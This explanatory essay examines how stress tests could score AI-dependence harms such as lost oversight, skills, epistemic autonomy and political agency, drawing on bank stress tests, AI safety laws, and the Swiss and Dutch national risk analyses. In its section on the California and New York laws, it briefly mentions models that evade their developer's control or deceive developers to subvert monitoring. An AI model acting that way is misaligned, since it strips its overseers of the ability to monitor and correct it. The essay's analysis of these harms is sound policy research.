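# Scoring stress-test outcomes for AI harms that have no monetary loss measure

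## What a bank stress test measures, and four AI harms it does not

In a bank stress test, a financial supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession or market crash. Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union run one every year or two and publish each bank's results. However complicated the scenario, the main result for each bank is a single figure, the lowest level its capital reaches, which a supervisor can compare with a required minimum.

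A government could in principle test a society's reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way: describe a bad scenario, estimate the damage and compare it with a limit. But people who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to oversee it, the skills it replaces, the capacity to form their own beliefs and their say in collective decisions, and analysts have no agreed unit for adding up these losses. As far as the public record shows, no one has run a full stress test of society's dependence on AI. Governments, researchers and supervisors have scored harms of this kind for their own purposes, and their work provides precedents and components for such a test. Judging their methods requires some understanding of how a bank supervisor uses the capital figure.

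### From a scenario to a capital ratio

Every test starts from a scenario, a set of assumed paths for unemployment, output, interest rates and asset prices over the next two or three years. For its newest round, the US Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent while house prices fall 30 percent, commercial property prices 39 percent and share prices 58 percent, according to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) warned against reading these scenarios as forecasts when it finalized them in February.

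Models then estimate each bank's losses and income under the scenario. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the banks. EU banks make many of the projections themselves using a common method, and supervisors scrutinize them (European Banking Authority, *The EBA publishes the results of its 2025 EU-wide stress test*, 2025). The Bank of England (2025) uses both its own estimates and the banks'.

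The supervisor uses the losses and income to calculate a capital ratio for each period of the scenario. The ratio is common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital divided by risk-weighted assets. CET1 capital is broadly the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or bondholders lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. Capital depletion is how far the ratio falls from its starting level to its lowest point in the scenario. The hurdle rate is the ratio the bank must stay above throughout, a British term for what American rules call a minimum regulatory ratio.

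Take a hypothetical bank with 65 billion of capital and 500 billion of risk-weighted assets, which gives it a ratio of 13 percent. By the worst point of the scenario it has lost 30 billion on loans and trading and earned 15 billion from its ordinary business. If it pays no tax or dividends and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the arithmetic runs:

- Capital at the low point: 65 − 30 + 15 = 50 billion
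- Capital ratio at the low point: 50 / 500 = 10 percent
- Capital depletion: 13 − 10 = 3 percentage points
- Headroom over a 4.5 percent hurdle rate: 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 percentage points, or 0.055 × 500 = 27.5 billion

The bank could lose another 27.5 billion before reaching the hurdle. Had it lost 60 billion instead of 30, its capital would have dropped to 20 billion, or 4 percent, leaving it 2.5 billion short. A supervisor would then know how much capital to ask for.

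### The latest results, and who sets a pass mark

All 32 banks in the Federal Reserve's 2026 test stayed above the 4.5 percent minimum, despite combined losses of nearly $708 billion. The results normally help set each bank's stress capital buffer, which is the capital it must hold above the minimum. In February, however, the Federal Reserve's Board froze those buffers until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on its models, so the 2026 results did not change any bank's requirement.

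The Bank of England's latest stress test results are dated 2 December 2025 on its *Bank Capital Stress Test* page. The test covered seven banks that account for 75 percent of lending to the UK real economy, according to MLex's *UK's largest banks found resilient to shocks in latest stress test* (2025). Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reported that the scenario combined a 28 percent fall in house prices with a central bank interest rate of 8 percent. The pass mark varies by bank. AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test* shows that Barclays' capital ratio fell to 9.3 percent against a minimum of 7.2 percent, and HSBC's to 11.9 percent against 5.8 percent. No bank had to strengthen its capital.

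The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU test, sets no pass mark in advance. In 2025 it tested 64 banks against a three-year scenario with €547 billion of losses. National supervisors and the European Central Bank use the results as one input to their regular reviews of each bank. The results can nonetheless be compared with existing capital rules, and the EBA reports in *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2025) that no bank fell below its CET1 requirement, but 17 fell to a level at which they would have to limit payouts such as dividends and bonuses. The UK column below also draws on *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* (2025), a note on the British test by the consultancy Deloitte.

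| | United States, June 2026 | United Kingdom, December 2025 | European Union, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate CET1 ratio at the start | 12.8% | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| Aggregate ratio at the low point | 11.2% | 11% | 12.1% |
| Capital depletion | 1.6 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Pass mark | 4.5% | Differs by bank; 6.2% in aggregate | None set in advance |
| Figures from | Federal Reserve | Mortgage Solutions, Deloitte | European Banking Authority |

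These figures are not a ranking of the three banking systems, because each authority wrote its own scenario and used its own method. The Federal Reserve tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026, and it cautions that even its own aggregates for those two years are not fully comparable.

### Five uses of a common unit

A supervisor can convert different losses into a common unit, capital. The supervisor can then add the losses, compare banks, set a threshold, prescribe a remedy in the same unit, and check the projection afterwards.

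A bank stress test adds up losses as different as credit card defaults and the collapse of a trading partner. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* breaks the $708 billion down into $625 billion on loans, $39 billion on items such as loans carried at fair value, $37 billion on trading and counterparties, and $7 billion on securities. Income then offsets the losses. Revenue after operating expenses came to $719 billion over nine quarters. After subtracting the non-loan losses and provisions somewhat larger than the loan losses, the banks together still made a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. Even so, their aggregate capital ratio fell by 1.6 points at its lowest. Supervisors watch the low point because a bank can fail in a bad quarter even if later quarters would have made the money back. Larger losses can also come with a smaller fall in capital. EU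 banks lost more in the 2025 test than in 2023 (€547 billion against €496 billion), but their capital depletion was smaller, 3.7 points against 4.79, mostly because they started out stronger and earned more.

The same conversion lets supervisors compare banks. A credit card lender and a custody bank run different businesses, but each has a capital ratio, and in the 2026 US test the low points ranged from 6.7 percent at First Citizens to 32.2 percent at Charles Schwab. The ratio also shows how far each bank fell, which a supervisor needs to know along with the low point. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* noted that Deutsche Bank's US business had the largest fall, 8.2 points. That business began at 22.6 percent, so it never came near the minimum, while First Citizens fell only 4.5 points but finished much closer to it.

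A threshold is more useful when the distance to it can be measured. One percentage point of capital ratio equals one percent of risk-weighted assets whether a bank's ratio is 12 percent or 6, so it is useful to know that Barclays cleared its minimum by 2.1 points and HSBC by 6.1. A scale that only ranks outcomes, such as "moderate" followed by "serious", would not show how far an outcome was from the threshold.

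Bank stress tests measure losses and remedies in the same unit, so a supervisor can estimate what a restriction on dividends is worth and compare it with the loss it is meant to cover. The Bank of England uses its results to help set capital buffers for individual banks and for the system as a whole. In the EU test, the payout limits at the 17 banks that crossed their triggers added 0.43 points to the projected aggregate ratio for 2027.

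Checking a projection afterwards is the weakest of the five in practice. An adverse scenario is hypothetical and rarely happens as the supervisor wrote it, so there is usually no outcome to compare with the projection. The EBA did a narrower check on losses from misconduct, such as fines. It compared what banks had projected for 2023 and 2024, under the milder baseline scenario of the 2023 test, with the losses that followed, and found that banks tended to underestimate their losses in the second year. The check covered one type of loss in ordinary conditions, and it was possible because the projection and the outcome were both amounts of money.

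### The figure is itself an estimate

Measures of AI harm should not have to be more precise than measures of bank capital. A bank's capital ratio at the start of a stress test comes from its accounts, but the ratio at the low point comes from a model and depends on the modeler's choices. In 2025 the Federal Reserve attributed part of that year's unusually small fall of 1.8 percentage points to "unintended volatility in the models", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). The EBA calculated its 2025 result under two versions of the same capital rules. For the same banks in the same scenario, capital depletion was 3.7 percentage points with the temporary reliefs now in force and 3.04 under the rules as they will stand in 2033.

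The standard used to judge banks can change from one stress test to the next, as can their results. Deloitte observed that the Bank of England had changed parts of its 2025 scenario and judged banks against a lower standard than before, and concluded that together the changes made the test less severe. The UK aggregate fall of 3.5 points matched the previous test's and was well below the 5.2 points of 2019, but the changes to the test account for some of the difference from 2019.

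Officials disagree about how to handle this. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) completed a reform meant to make the test more open and its results steadier. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board approved it by 6 votes to 1. The Board will invite public comment on scenarios and material model changes every year and, from 2028, will average a bank's two most recent results. Governor Michael Barr voted against the reform, objecting that it would leave the system relying on a test that lacks credibility, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Both sides assume the test should produce a capital ratio and disagree about how to estimate it, which is a much smaller disagreement than one over what to measure.

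*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper that two Federal Reserve system economists wrote in a personal capacity, studies AI agents, which are systems that take consequential actions on their own. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the bank regulator's formula for expected credit loss (probability of default, times the share lost, times the amount exposed) to AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or reach. In their view, agents' harms have no equivalent of capital. They argue that the risk must be expressed as a vector, which is a list with one entry for each kind of harm, or as a set. Their own measure is the set of all safeguard combinations that would be acceptable. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem. Still, their decision to give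 up the single figure for AI agents rather than stretch it is telling because they specialize in bank risk.

### Four harms without a unit

Central banks examine AI in their own field, mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk, as in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The four harms here are broader. Three of the examples below adapt mechanisms from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

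Human oversight is people's ability to notice, question and reverse what an AI system decides or does. Suppose a manufacturer lets AI systems choose its suppliers and approve its investments, and the systems make too many decisions too quickly for any manager to review. The managers keep their formal authority, but in practice they learn of a bad decision only from its effects.

Loss of skill means people can no longer do a task themselves, or do it worse than before. It can begin before the technology is ready. If an accounting firm expects software to take over routine audits within a few years, it has little reason to train junior staff to do them now, and they have little reason to learn. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

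Epistemic autonomy is people's ability to form beliefs and value judgments by their own reasoning. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote in a referendum, adopts the answer and cannot give a reason for it has lost some of that ability, even if the answer was good. The harm lies in how the voter formed the belief, so a count of false beliefs would not measure it.

Political agency is people's ability to influence the collective decisions that bind them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, that reason would weaken, even if every citizen could still vote.

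Some of this damage would show up as a monetary loss, for instance when an unsupervised system makes a costly mistake. But a decline in oversight could also improve a bank's stress-test result. The Federal Reserve's calculation subtracts about $1.5 trillion of operating expenses from the banks' income. A bank that dismissed the employees who check its AI system's lending decisions would reduce its share of those expenses, and its projected capital ratio would rise unless the models also included a loss from the missing checks.

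The four harms are also hard to add because they overlap. An accountant who never learned to audit cannot oversee an AI system that audits, so a loss of skill is partly a loss of oversight, and a simple sum would count the overlap twice. Double counting is less of a problem for bank losses because accounting rules assign each loss to one line.

### Harm without a single event

Stress scenarios usually begin with a shock. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in six steps, that even without one, humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. They call this gradual disempowerment.

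"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, and that nothing guarantees this. They do so because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labor and thought to function. A state needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. In the United States, according to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and labor's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI takes over the work, these systems will depend less on people. People will also have less deliberate influence, since strikes and boycotts require workers and consumers who matter. AI systems may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Losses of influence can then spread from one system to another. For example,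 companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. The paper's conclusion is that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

This can all happen without an accident, an attack or an AI system that seeks power. Each decision to adopt AI can make sense for the firm or agency that makes it, and competition penalizes those that hold back. Output might grow quickly throughout. In a milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the usual economic indicators look healthy.

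Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not claim to have measured the process. The argument depends heavily on its second step. If laws, courts and elections can protect people whose labor nobody needs, those people may keep their influence after their labor is replaced. Such institutions have always operated while human labor was needed, so their record doesn't show whether they could protect people without that need. The paper's own figure for labor's share was steady for a century, which gives no sign on that measure that the process had begun. People might also stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might fail to coordinate, because the pressures in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. They list estimating the degree of disempowerment among the tasks for research.

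The argument also creates a timing problem for test designers, in addition to the missing unit. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario runs for nine quarters, and by the end the aggregate capital ratio has recovered to 12.7 percent, almost its starting level. A slow, irreversible decline has no recovery, so its lowest point would fall on the last date the analyst measured, and over nine quarters the decline might be too small to detect.

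Analysts can put a price on such harms, as Switzerland does in its national risk analysis, or use one or more of three main substitutes for the capital figure. In multi-criteria scoring, they rate an outcome on several criteria and combine the ratings by a stated rule. In a withdrawal test, they remove the AI and measure how well people or organizations perform without it. In supervisory judgment, an official bases a rating or decision on evidence and reasoning instead of a fixed formula, as the Federal Reserve did when it could object to a bank's capital plan on qualitative grounds.

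## Deaths and dollars in AI law, and francs in the Swiss national risk analysis

The obvious way to give the four harms a common unit is to put a price on each. Governments already price some harms that nobody buys or sells. A transport ministry puts a money value on preventing a death when deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous junction, and courts award sums for a lost hand. Economists usually derive such prices from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a harm, or willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for it. If an analyst had prices for harms such as a lost skill or a lost say in government, they could add the harms together much as a bank adds up its losses.

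The lawmakers and companies that have set thresholds for severe AI harm have not tried this. They count casualties and money.

### The thresholds in California, New York and at OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

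New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition after a 2026 amendment. The act is not yet in force, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like California's law, does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage, so a stock market slump after an AI accident could not push the loss past $1 billion.

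OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy for deciding which AI capabilities need special safeguards, sets a much higher bar. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework and classed the model Astra as having reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The text may soon change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

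| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | OpenAI Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Same | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
| Money | More than $1 billion of property damage, excluding lost equity value | Same | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | Company policy, under revision |

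Each text lists the two measures separately and gives no way to convert one into the other. In California, an incident that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, and the law has no rule for adding the injuries and the damage together.

Loss of skill, epistemic autonomy and political agency cannot reach the California or New York threshold on their own. If every voter in California adopted a chatbot's opinions, there would be no casualties and no damaged property. Loss of human oversight comes closer, because both laws mention it, but a model that acts without oversight matters under these laws only if people die or property is lost. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, which again depends on casualties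 and dollars. The manufacturer whose managers let AI systems choose suppliers too quickly for anyone to review would have nothing to report, because the managers gave up control rather than the systems evading it.

OpenAI's definition is slightly broader. "Economic damage" covers more than property damage and need not come from one incident, so a loss of skill that cut national output by hundreds of billions of dollars could qualify as severe. The framework then applies four further criteria before OpenAI tracks a capability closely. The harm must have a plausible causal path, the capability behind it must be measurable, the harm must be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of influence might meet the last criterion by being irreversible, but the capability behind it would be hard to measure. The framework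 again partly covers oversight, since OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration could threaten human control of the system.

OpenAI once had a threshold much closer to epistemic autonomy. The first version of its framework included persuasion, and the Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the category in the 2025 version, which Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm, an explanation that the blogger thezvi quotes and rejects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The removal is consistent with that definition, but it also means that the choice of unit determined which harms the company would track.

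### Two proposals for AI stress tests

Two papers from 2026 propose stress tests for AI, and both use only economic and financial measures. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models an economy in which AI works well and adoption is fast. Firms replace workers to save money, and those workers then have less to spend. Demand weakens, which squeezes profits and pushes other firms to replace workers too. New kinds of work counteract this. Whether the process stabilizes or reinforces itself depends on how fast AI improves, firms adopt it and new work appears.

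Chen runs the model with AI capability growing at 5, 20 or 40 percent a year and no government response. In the 20 percent scenario, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the 2007–09 recession. The paper also estimates the effect on loan defaults. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times the debt payments has about a 2 percent chance of default in a year. A permanent 20 percent pay cut raises that to 18 percent, and a 30 percent cut to 40 percent. A bank supervisor could use these figures directly in a capital test.

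Chen stresses that the results are conditional. Across 2,000 random draws of all the parameters, the median outcome is benign, and about 14 percent of the draws end in a severe fall in demand. The printed proof of when the process becomes explosive appears to contain a sign error, because under its formula stronger displacement makes the economy more stable.

Chen's test covers one element of gradual disempowerment, the share of national income that goes to labor, but the result depends on the data series. Chen's series, for US nonfarm businesses, has fallen about 19 percent from its 1960 peak, while Kulveit and colleagues described labor's share as steady. The test does not cover loss of human control, which Chen treats as logically independent of an economic crisis.

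Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, are concerned with financial markets where many investors rely on similar AI systems. They propose a Macroprudential AI Stress Test, "macroprudential" meaning that it covers the financial system as a whole. Supervisors would simulate a shock that misleads many AI systems at once, measure how alike the systems are, trace the knock-on effects, and demand extra capital from firms whose models are too closely correlated. Between tests they would watch an AI Monoculture Index, which is the product of three factors:

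- Adoption share is the fraction of institutional investors that use AI to trade. The paper puts it at about 0.70.
- Signal correlation is the extent to which the AI systems receive the same information and make the same errors, from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.60.
- Performative feedback is how strongly the systems' predictions change the values they are predicting, for instance when a forecast moves a price and the system later retrains on that price. The estimate is 0.28.

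The index is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.12. Meng and Chen adjust for how easily trades move prices and conclude that the interaction makes losses in extreme events 18 to 54 percent larger. They concede that the feedback estimate is the weakest of the three, because their method cannot fully separate feedback from learning by investors.

Because the factors multiply, the index is zero whenever one of them is zero. If fund managers' AI systems made independent mistakes, the index would be zero even if every manager had forgotten how to value a company without AI. This is odd, because loss of skill is central to the paper's own model, in which human judgment deteriorates while investors depend on AI, making the dependence hard to undo. In the simulation, the market takes about 8 years to move to near-uniform AI use and more than 15 to move back. Meng and Chen address this problem through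 separate proposals, including limits on dependence, tests of whether staff can override the AI, and quarterly "fire drills". Lost skill affects the financial result only to the extent that it makes a crash worse.

### Twelve kinds of damage in one currency

Switzerland goes further than either proposal by putting a monetary value directly on social harms. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection compares hazards as different as earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks in a national risk analysis. The 2020 edition covered 44 hazards. For each hazard, experts write a scenario and estimate the damage on the twelve indicators set out in the office's method report, *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2020).

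| Area | Damage indicators |
|---|---|
| People | Deaths; injured and sick people; people in need of assistance |
| Environment | Damaged ecosystems |
| Economy | Damage to assets and cost of the response; reduced economic output |
| Society | Interrupted supplies; disrupted public order and internal security; damage to the country's reputation; lost confidence in the state and its institutions; reduced territorial integrity; damaged cultural property |

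Two of the society indicators resemble the four AI harms. The experts estimate disruption of public order in person-days, the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days it lasts. Loss of confidence in the state has no natural unit, so they judge how serious it would be and how long it would last.

The office converts these estimates into francs using marginal costs, the amounts society is willing to pay to prevent one more unit of each kind of damage, such as one more death or one more person-day of disorder. It multiplies each estimate by its marginal cost and adds the twelve results to get the total damage from the scenario. It plots this total against how often the event is likely to occur or, for deliberate acts such as terrorism, how plausible it is.

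Suppose a fault in an AI system stops benefit payments and emergency dispatch in part of the country for three days. With prices invented for the example, the calculation might run:

- Deaths: 10 × 5 million = 50 million francs
- Public order: 200,000 people × 3 days × 500 = 300 million
- Lost output and repairs: 400 million
- Lost confidence in the state, which experts judge serious but temporary: 150 million
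- Total: 900 million francs

If the experts instead judged the loss of confidence to be lasting, and this were priced at 500 million, the total would be 1.25 billion. That one change of wording would add as much to the total as all the deaths and disorder in the example. Although the total looks like a capital figure, it combines counts and expert opinions that have each been given a price.

The method has nonetheless produced a ranking that officials can use. The 2020 edition ranked a long winter power shortage among the country's largest risks, along with an influenza pandemic. The experts estimated the damage from the shortage at more than 100 billion francs. Such a shortage kills some people, halts production, interrupts supplies for millions and may weaken trust in the authorities. Without a common unit, it would be hard to say whether it was worse than a pandemic. The only thing a bank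 supervisor would find missing is a pass mark, because the analysis is used to set priorities and puts no limit on how large a risk may be.

The confidence indicator is a weak measure of harm from AI dependence, because people can have great confidence in a state they no longer influence. If AI systems ran public services well and officials stopped responding to voters, confidence might rise, and the Swiss method would record no damage. The public order indicator has the same defect, because gradual disempowerment could happen without disorder. The office could add an indicator for political agency with its own marginal cost, but it would then need to know what political agency is worth and to whom.

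### What people pay to keep a decision

There is good experimental evidence that people put a money value on making decisions themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz wanted to separate that value from the ordinary advantage of control, which is that people can choose what suits them.

Each pair of participants had a "principal" and an "agent". Whoever held the decision right chose between two projects, on which the pair's interests partly conflicted, and decided how much costly effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success. The principal began with the right and could hand it over to the agent. Before learning the agent's choices, the principal named the lowest agent effort at which they would accept handing it over. If the agent's effort reached that level, the agent's choices applied. Otherwise the principal's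 did. Under this rule, principals did best by naming their true minimum.

At that minimum, a principal is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option is also a lottery, with known chances and known payoffs for both people. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers offered the same participants both lotteries with no decision attached and asked what sure payment would be just as good. If principals had cared only about the payoffs, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from giving up the decision about 17 percent more, so they had in effect required that much extra to let someone else decide.

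The comparison is convincing because it rules out most other explanations. Dislike of risk or concern for the agent's earnings would affect both parts of the experiment alike. A large majority of participants placed a positive value on the decision right itself. So people attach a monetary value to at least some autonomy, and an analyst who counted only the consequences of handing decisions to AI would omit that value.

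The 17 percent figure can't be used as a price for the four harms, though. It comes from one clearly described choice in a laboratory game, made by people who knew what they were giving up and could decide for themselves again in the next round. That is very different from a lifetime of handing judgments to a chatbot, or a whole electorate losing its influence.

### Income, adaptation, incommensurable values and votes

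Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A cleaner and a banker may care equally about their say in government, but the banker can pay more to keep it, so simply adding up their answers would count the banker's loss as larger. Appraisers can correct for this. The Swiss method applies one marginal cost to each kind of damage, whoever suffers it. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to appraising public spending, allows analysts to weight money by income. With its standard parameter, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median. For AI, the correction would have to change over time. If labor income fell as in Chen's faster scenarios, workers could offer less each year to recover their influence, and an unweighted price would fall even as the harm grew.

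The harm's effect on the preferences themselves is harder to correct. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes people who stop wanting what they cannot have. Someone who has relied on AI for ten years may see little value in forming an opinion unaided, and may be unable to imagine doing it well. Chatbot users also tend to approve of conversations that researchers rate as potentially disempowering. A price taken late could therefore be low because the damage had already been done. Analysts can instead ask people before they become dependent and hold that price fixed. This helps with skills that people still have, but it lets today's adults set the price for children who will grow up with AI. Some changes of preference are also reasonable. Few people who gave up mental arithmetic for calculators want it back, yet an analysis using an early price would count all of them as harmed.

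Some philosophers doubt that a correct price exists. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a citizen cannot say whether keeping the right to vote is better or worse than receiving 50,000 francs. If the two were equally good, adding 100 francs should make the money better. If the citizen still cannot say which is better, the two were not equal, so 50,000 francs is not the price of the vote. Raz also argued that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. For example, a person who would sell a friendship shows that it was not much of a friendship.

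Defenders of pricing answer that governments make such trade-offs anyway. A ministry that spends 10 million on human reviewers of AI decisions, but declines to spend 20 million, has put some limit on what oversight is worth, and any set of weights in a scoring system also implies prices. This is a good reply to officials who claim to avoid trade-offs. But a choice shows only what someone decided on one occasion, and the implied prices may differ wildly between ministries. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), pointed out that options can be comparable without sharing a unit of value. A government could sensibly judge that losing free elections is worse than losing a year's growth without being able to say how much worse. That judgment would be enough to rank two scenarios, but not to measure how far either is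 from a threshold.

Political agency is also hard to price because each person holds only a small part of it. Suppose an election has 10 million voters, and one party's victory would cost each of them $1,000. If a single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, selling it costs the seller a tenth of a cent on average, so an offer of $20 looks generous. A buyer could get just over half the votes for about $100 million and impose a loss of $10 billion. Adding up the prices individuals would accept therefore gives the wrong value for the whole. A similar problem arises when many people each hand a little of their political judgment to AI.

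Economists can avoid this by asking what people would pay together. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues (1992) asked American households whether they would vote for a program to prevent another such spill if it raised their taxes by a stated amount. The median household would pay about $31, or some $2.8 billion nationally, to protect a part of Alaska that few of the respondents would ever visit. Economists could use a similar survey to estimate what tax people would accept to prevent a future in which elections continue but have little effect.

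It is less clear that the answers would track the size of the harm. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Supporters of such surveys blame poor design and cite other surveys in which people would pay more for larger benefits. But birds are easier to count and picture than political agency. If people would pay about the same to prevent a hundred times as many bird deaths, a survey may not distinguish a mild loss of influence from a nearly total one.

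## Scoring several criteria at once in the Dutch national risk assessment

Like the Swiss government, the Dutch government has to compare threats as different as floods, pandemics and foreign interference, but its analysts rate each scenario from A to E on a fixed list of criteria instead of first pricing the damage. An expert can therefore rate damage to democracy without saying what democracy is worth. Whoever later combines the letters still has to decide how much weight to give that damage relative to the other criteria.

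### From a scenario to a letter

The method goes back to a security strategy that the government approved in 2007. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) presented the multi-criteria analysis it uses. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (ANV), a network that includes research institutes and the two Dutch intelligence services, does the scoring. According to its *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*, the ANV assessed a few threats a year until 2014, then produced broader reports in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

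*Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account of the process in English. The criteria have changed since then, and ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) gives the current ones. The 25 Dutch safety regions use a similar method, and the public safety institute NIPV issued a guide to it, *Handleiding Regionale risico inventarisatie en analyse*, in March 2026.

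A working group first writes a scenario describing an event or gradual process, including its cause, context and consequences. For each criterion in turn, experts then decide whether it applies, check that the scenario contains enough information to judge it, and choose a class: A (limited), B (substantial), C (serious), D (very serious) or E (catastrophic). Where they are unsure or disagree, they record a lower and an upper score beside the most likely one. They also estimate how likely the scenario is to occur within five years. That estimate covers a cluster of similar scenarios, such as the murder of any well-known Dutch person by a certain type of terrorist group, because the exact scenario will almost certainly never happen.

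The Dutch national risk assessment used ten criteria in 2012 and now uses eighteen. The *ANV methodology*, a summary by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, groups them under six national interests.

| National interest | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | Dutch territory; international position; digital infrastructure; territory of allies |
| Physical safety | Fatalities; seriously injured and chronically ill people; lack of basic needs |
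| Economic security | Costs; vitality of the economy |
| Ecological security | Long-term damage to nature |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; damage to the democratic constitutional system; societal impact |
| International legal order | State sovereignty and peaceful coexistence; human rights treaties; the international financial system; multilateral institutions; unstable neighboring states |

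Some letter scores are based on measurements. For example, a flood that makes 500 square kilometers unusable for three weeks scores a B in the table for Dutch territory, and the experts raise it to a C if the area has more than 1,000 people per square kilometer. ANV states that the criteria for social and political stability are meant to predict possible consequences for society, rather than to aim at measurable units as the criteria for deaths and costs do.

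### The criterion for damage to democracy

Criterion 5.2 covers damage to the institutions of the Dutch democratic constitutional state, or to the rights, freedoms and other core values in its constitution. The damage must be a structural obstruction, not an isolated incident, and it includes undermining that shows its effects only later. The experts judge the damage to each of five indicators as none, limited or considerable.

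| Indicator | Examples of considerable damage |
|---|---|
| Political representation | It affects a large share of national or local politicians, or people abandon elections en masse and look for other ways to run the democracy |
| Public administration | It affects a large part of government, or large groups settle public business among themselves or set up their own administration |
| Public order and security | It affects a large part of the security services, or the state loses its monopoly on force in several places |
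| Independent courts | It affects a large part of the judiciary, many members of parliament question the courts' functioning or breach the separation of powers, or large groups run courts of their own |
| Rights and freedoms | Parliament or the constitution confirms the loss, or officials, extremists or criminals make the rights impossible to use in a substantial area |

For the four institutions, damage is also considerable if their integrity is in doubt at every level.

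The experts then grade the overall damage. It is limited if no indicator has more than limited damage, considerable if at least half of the relevant indicators have considerable damage, and medium otherwise. This grade and the number of relevant indicators determine the letter.

| Grade | 1 or 2 indicators | 3 or 4 indicators | 5 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Medium | – | C | D |
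| Considerable | C | D | E |

Two corrections can then raise the letter. It goes up one class if the damage is limited but lasts more than six months on every relevant indicator. It becomes an E instead of a D if four indicators are relevant and all show considerable damage.

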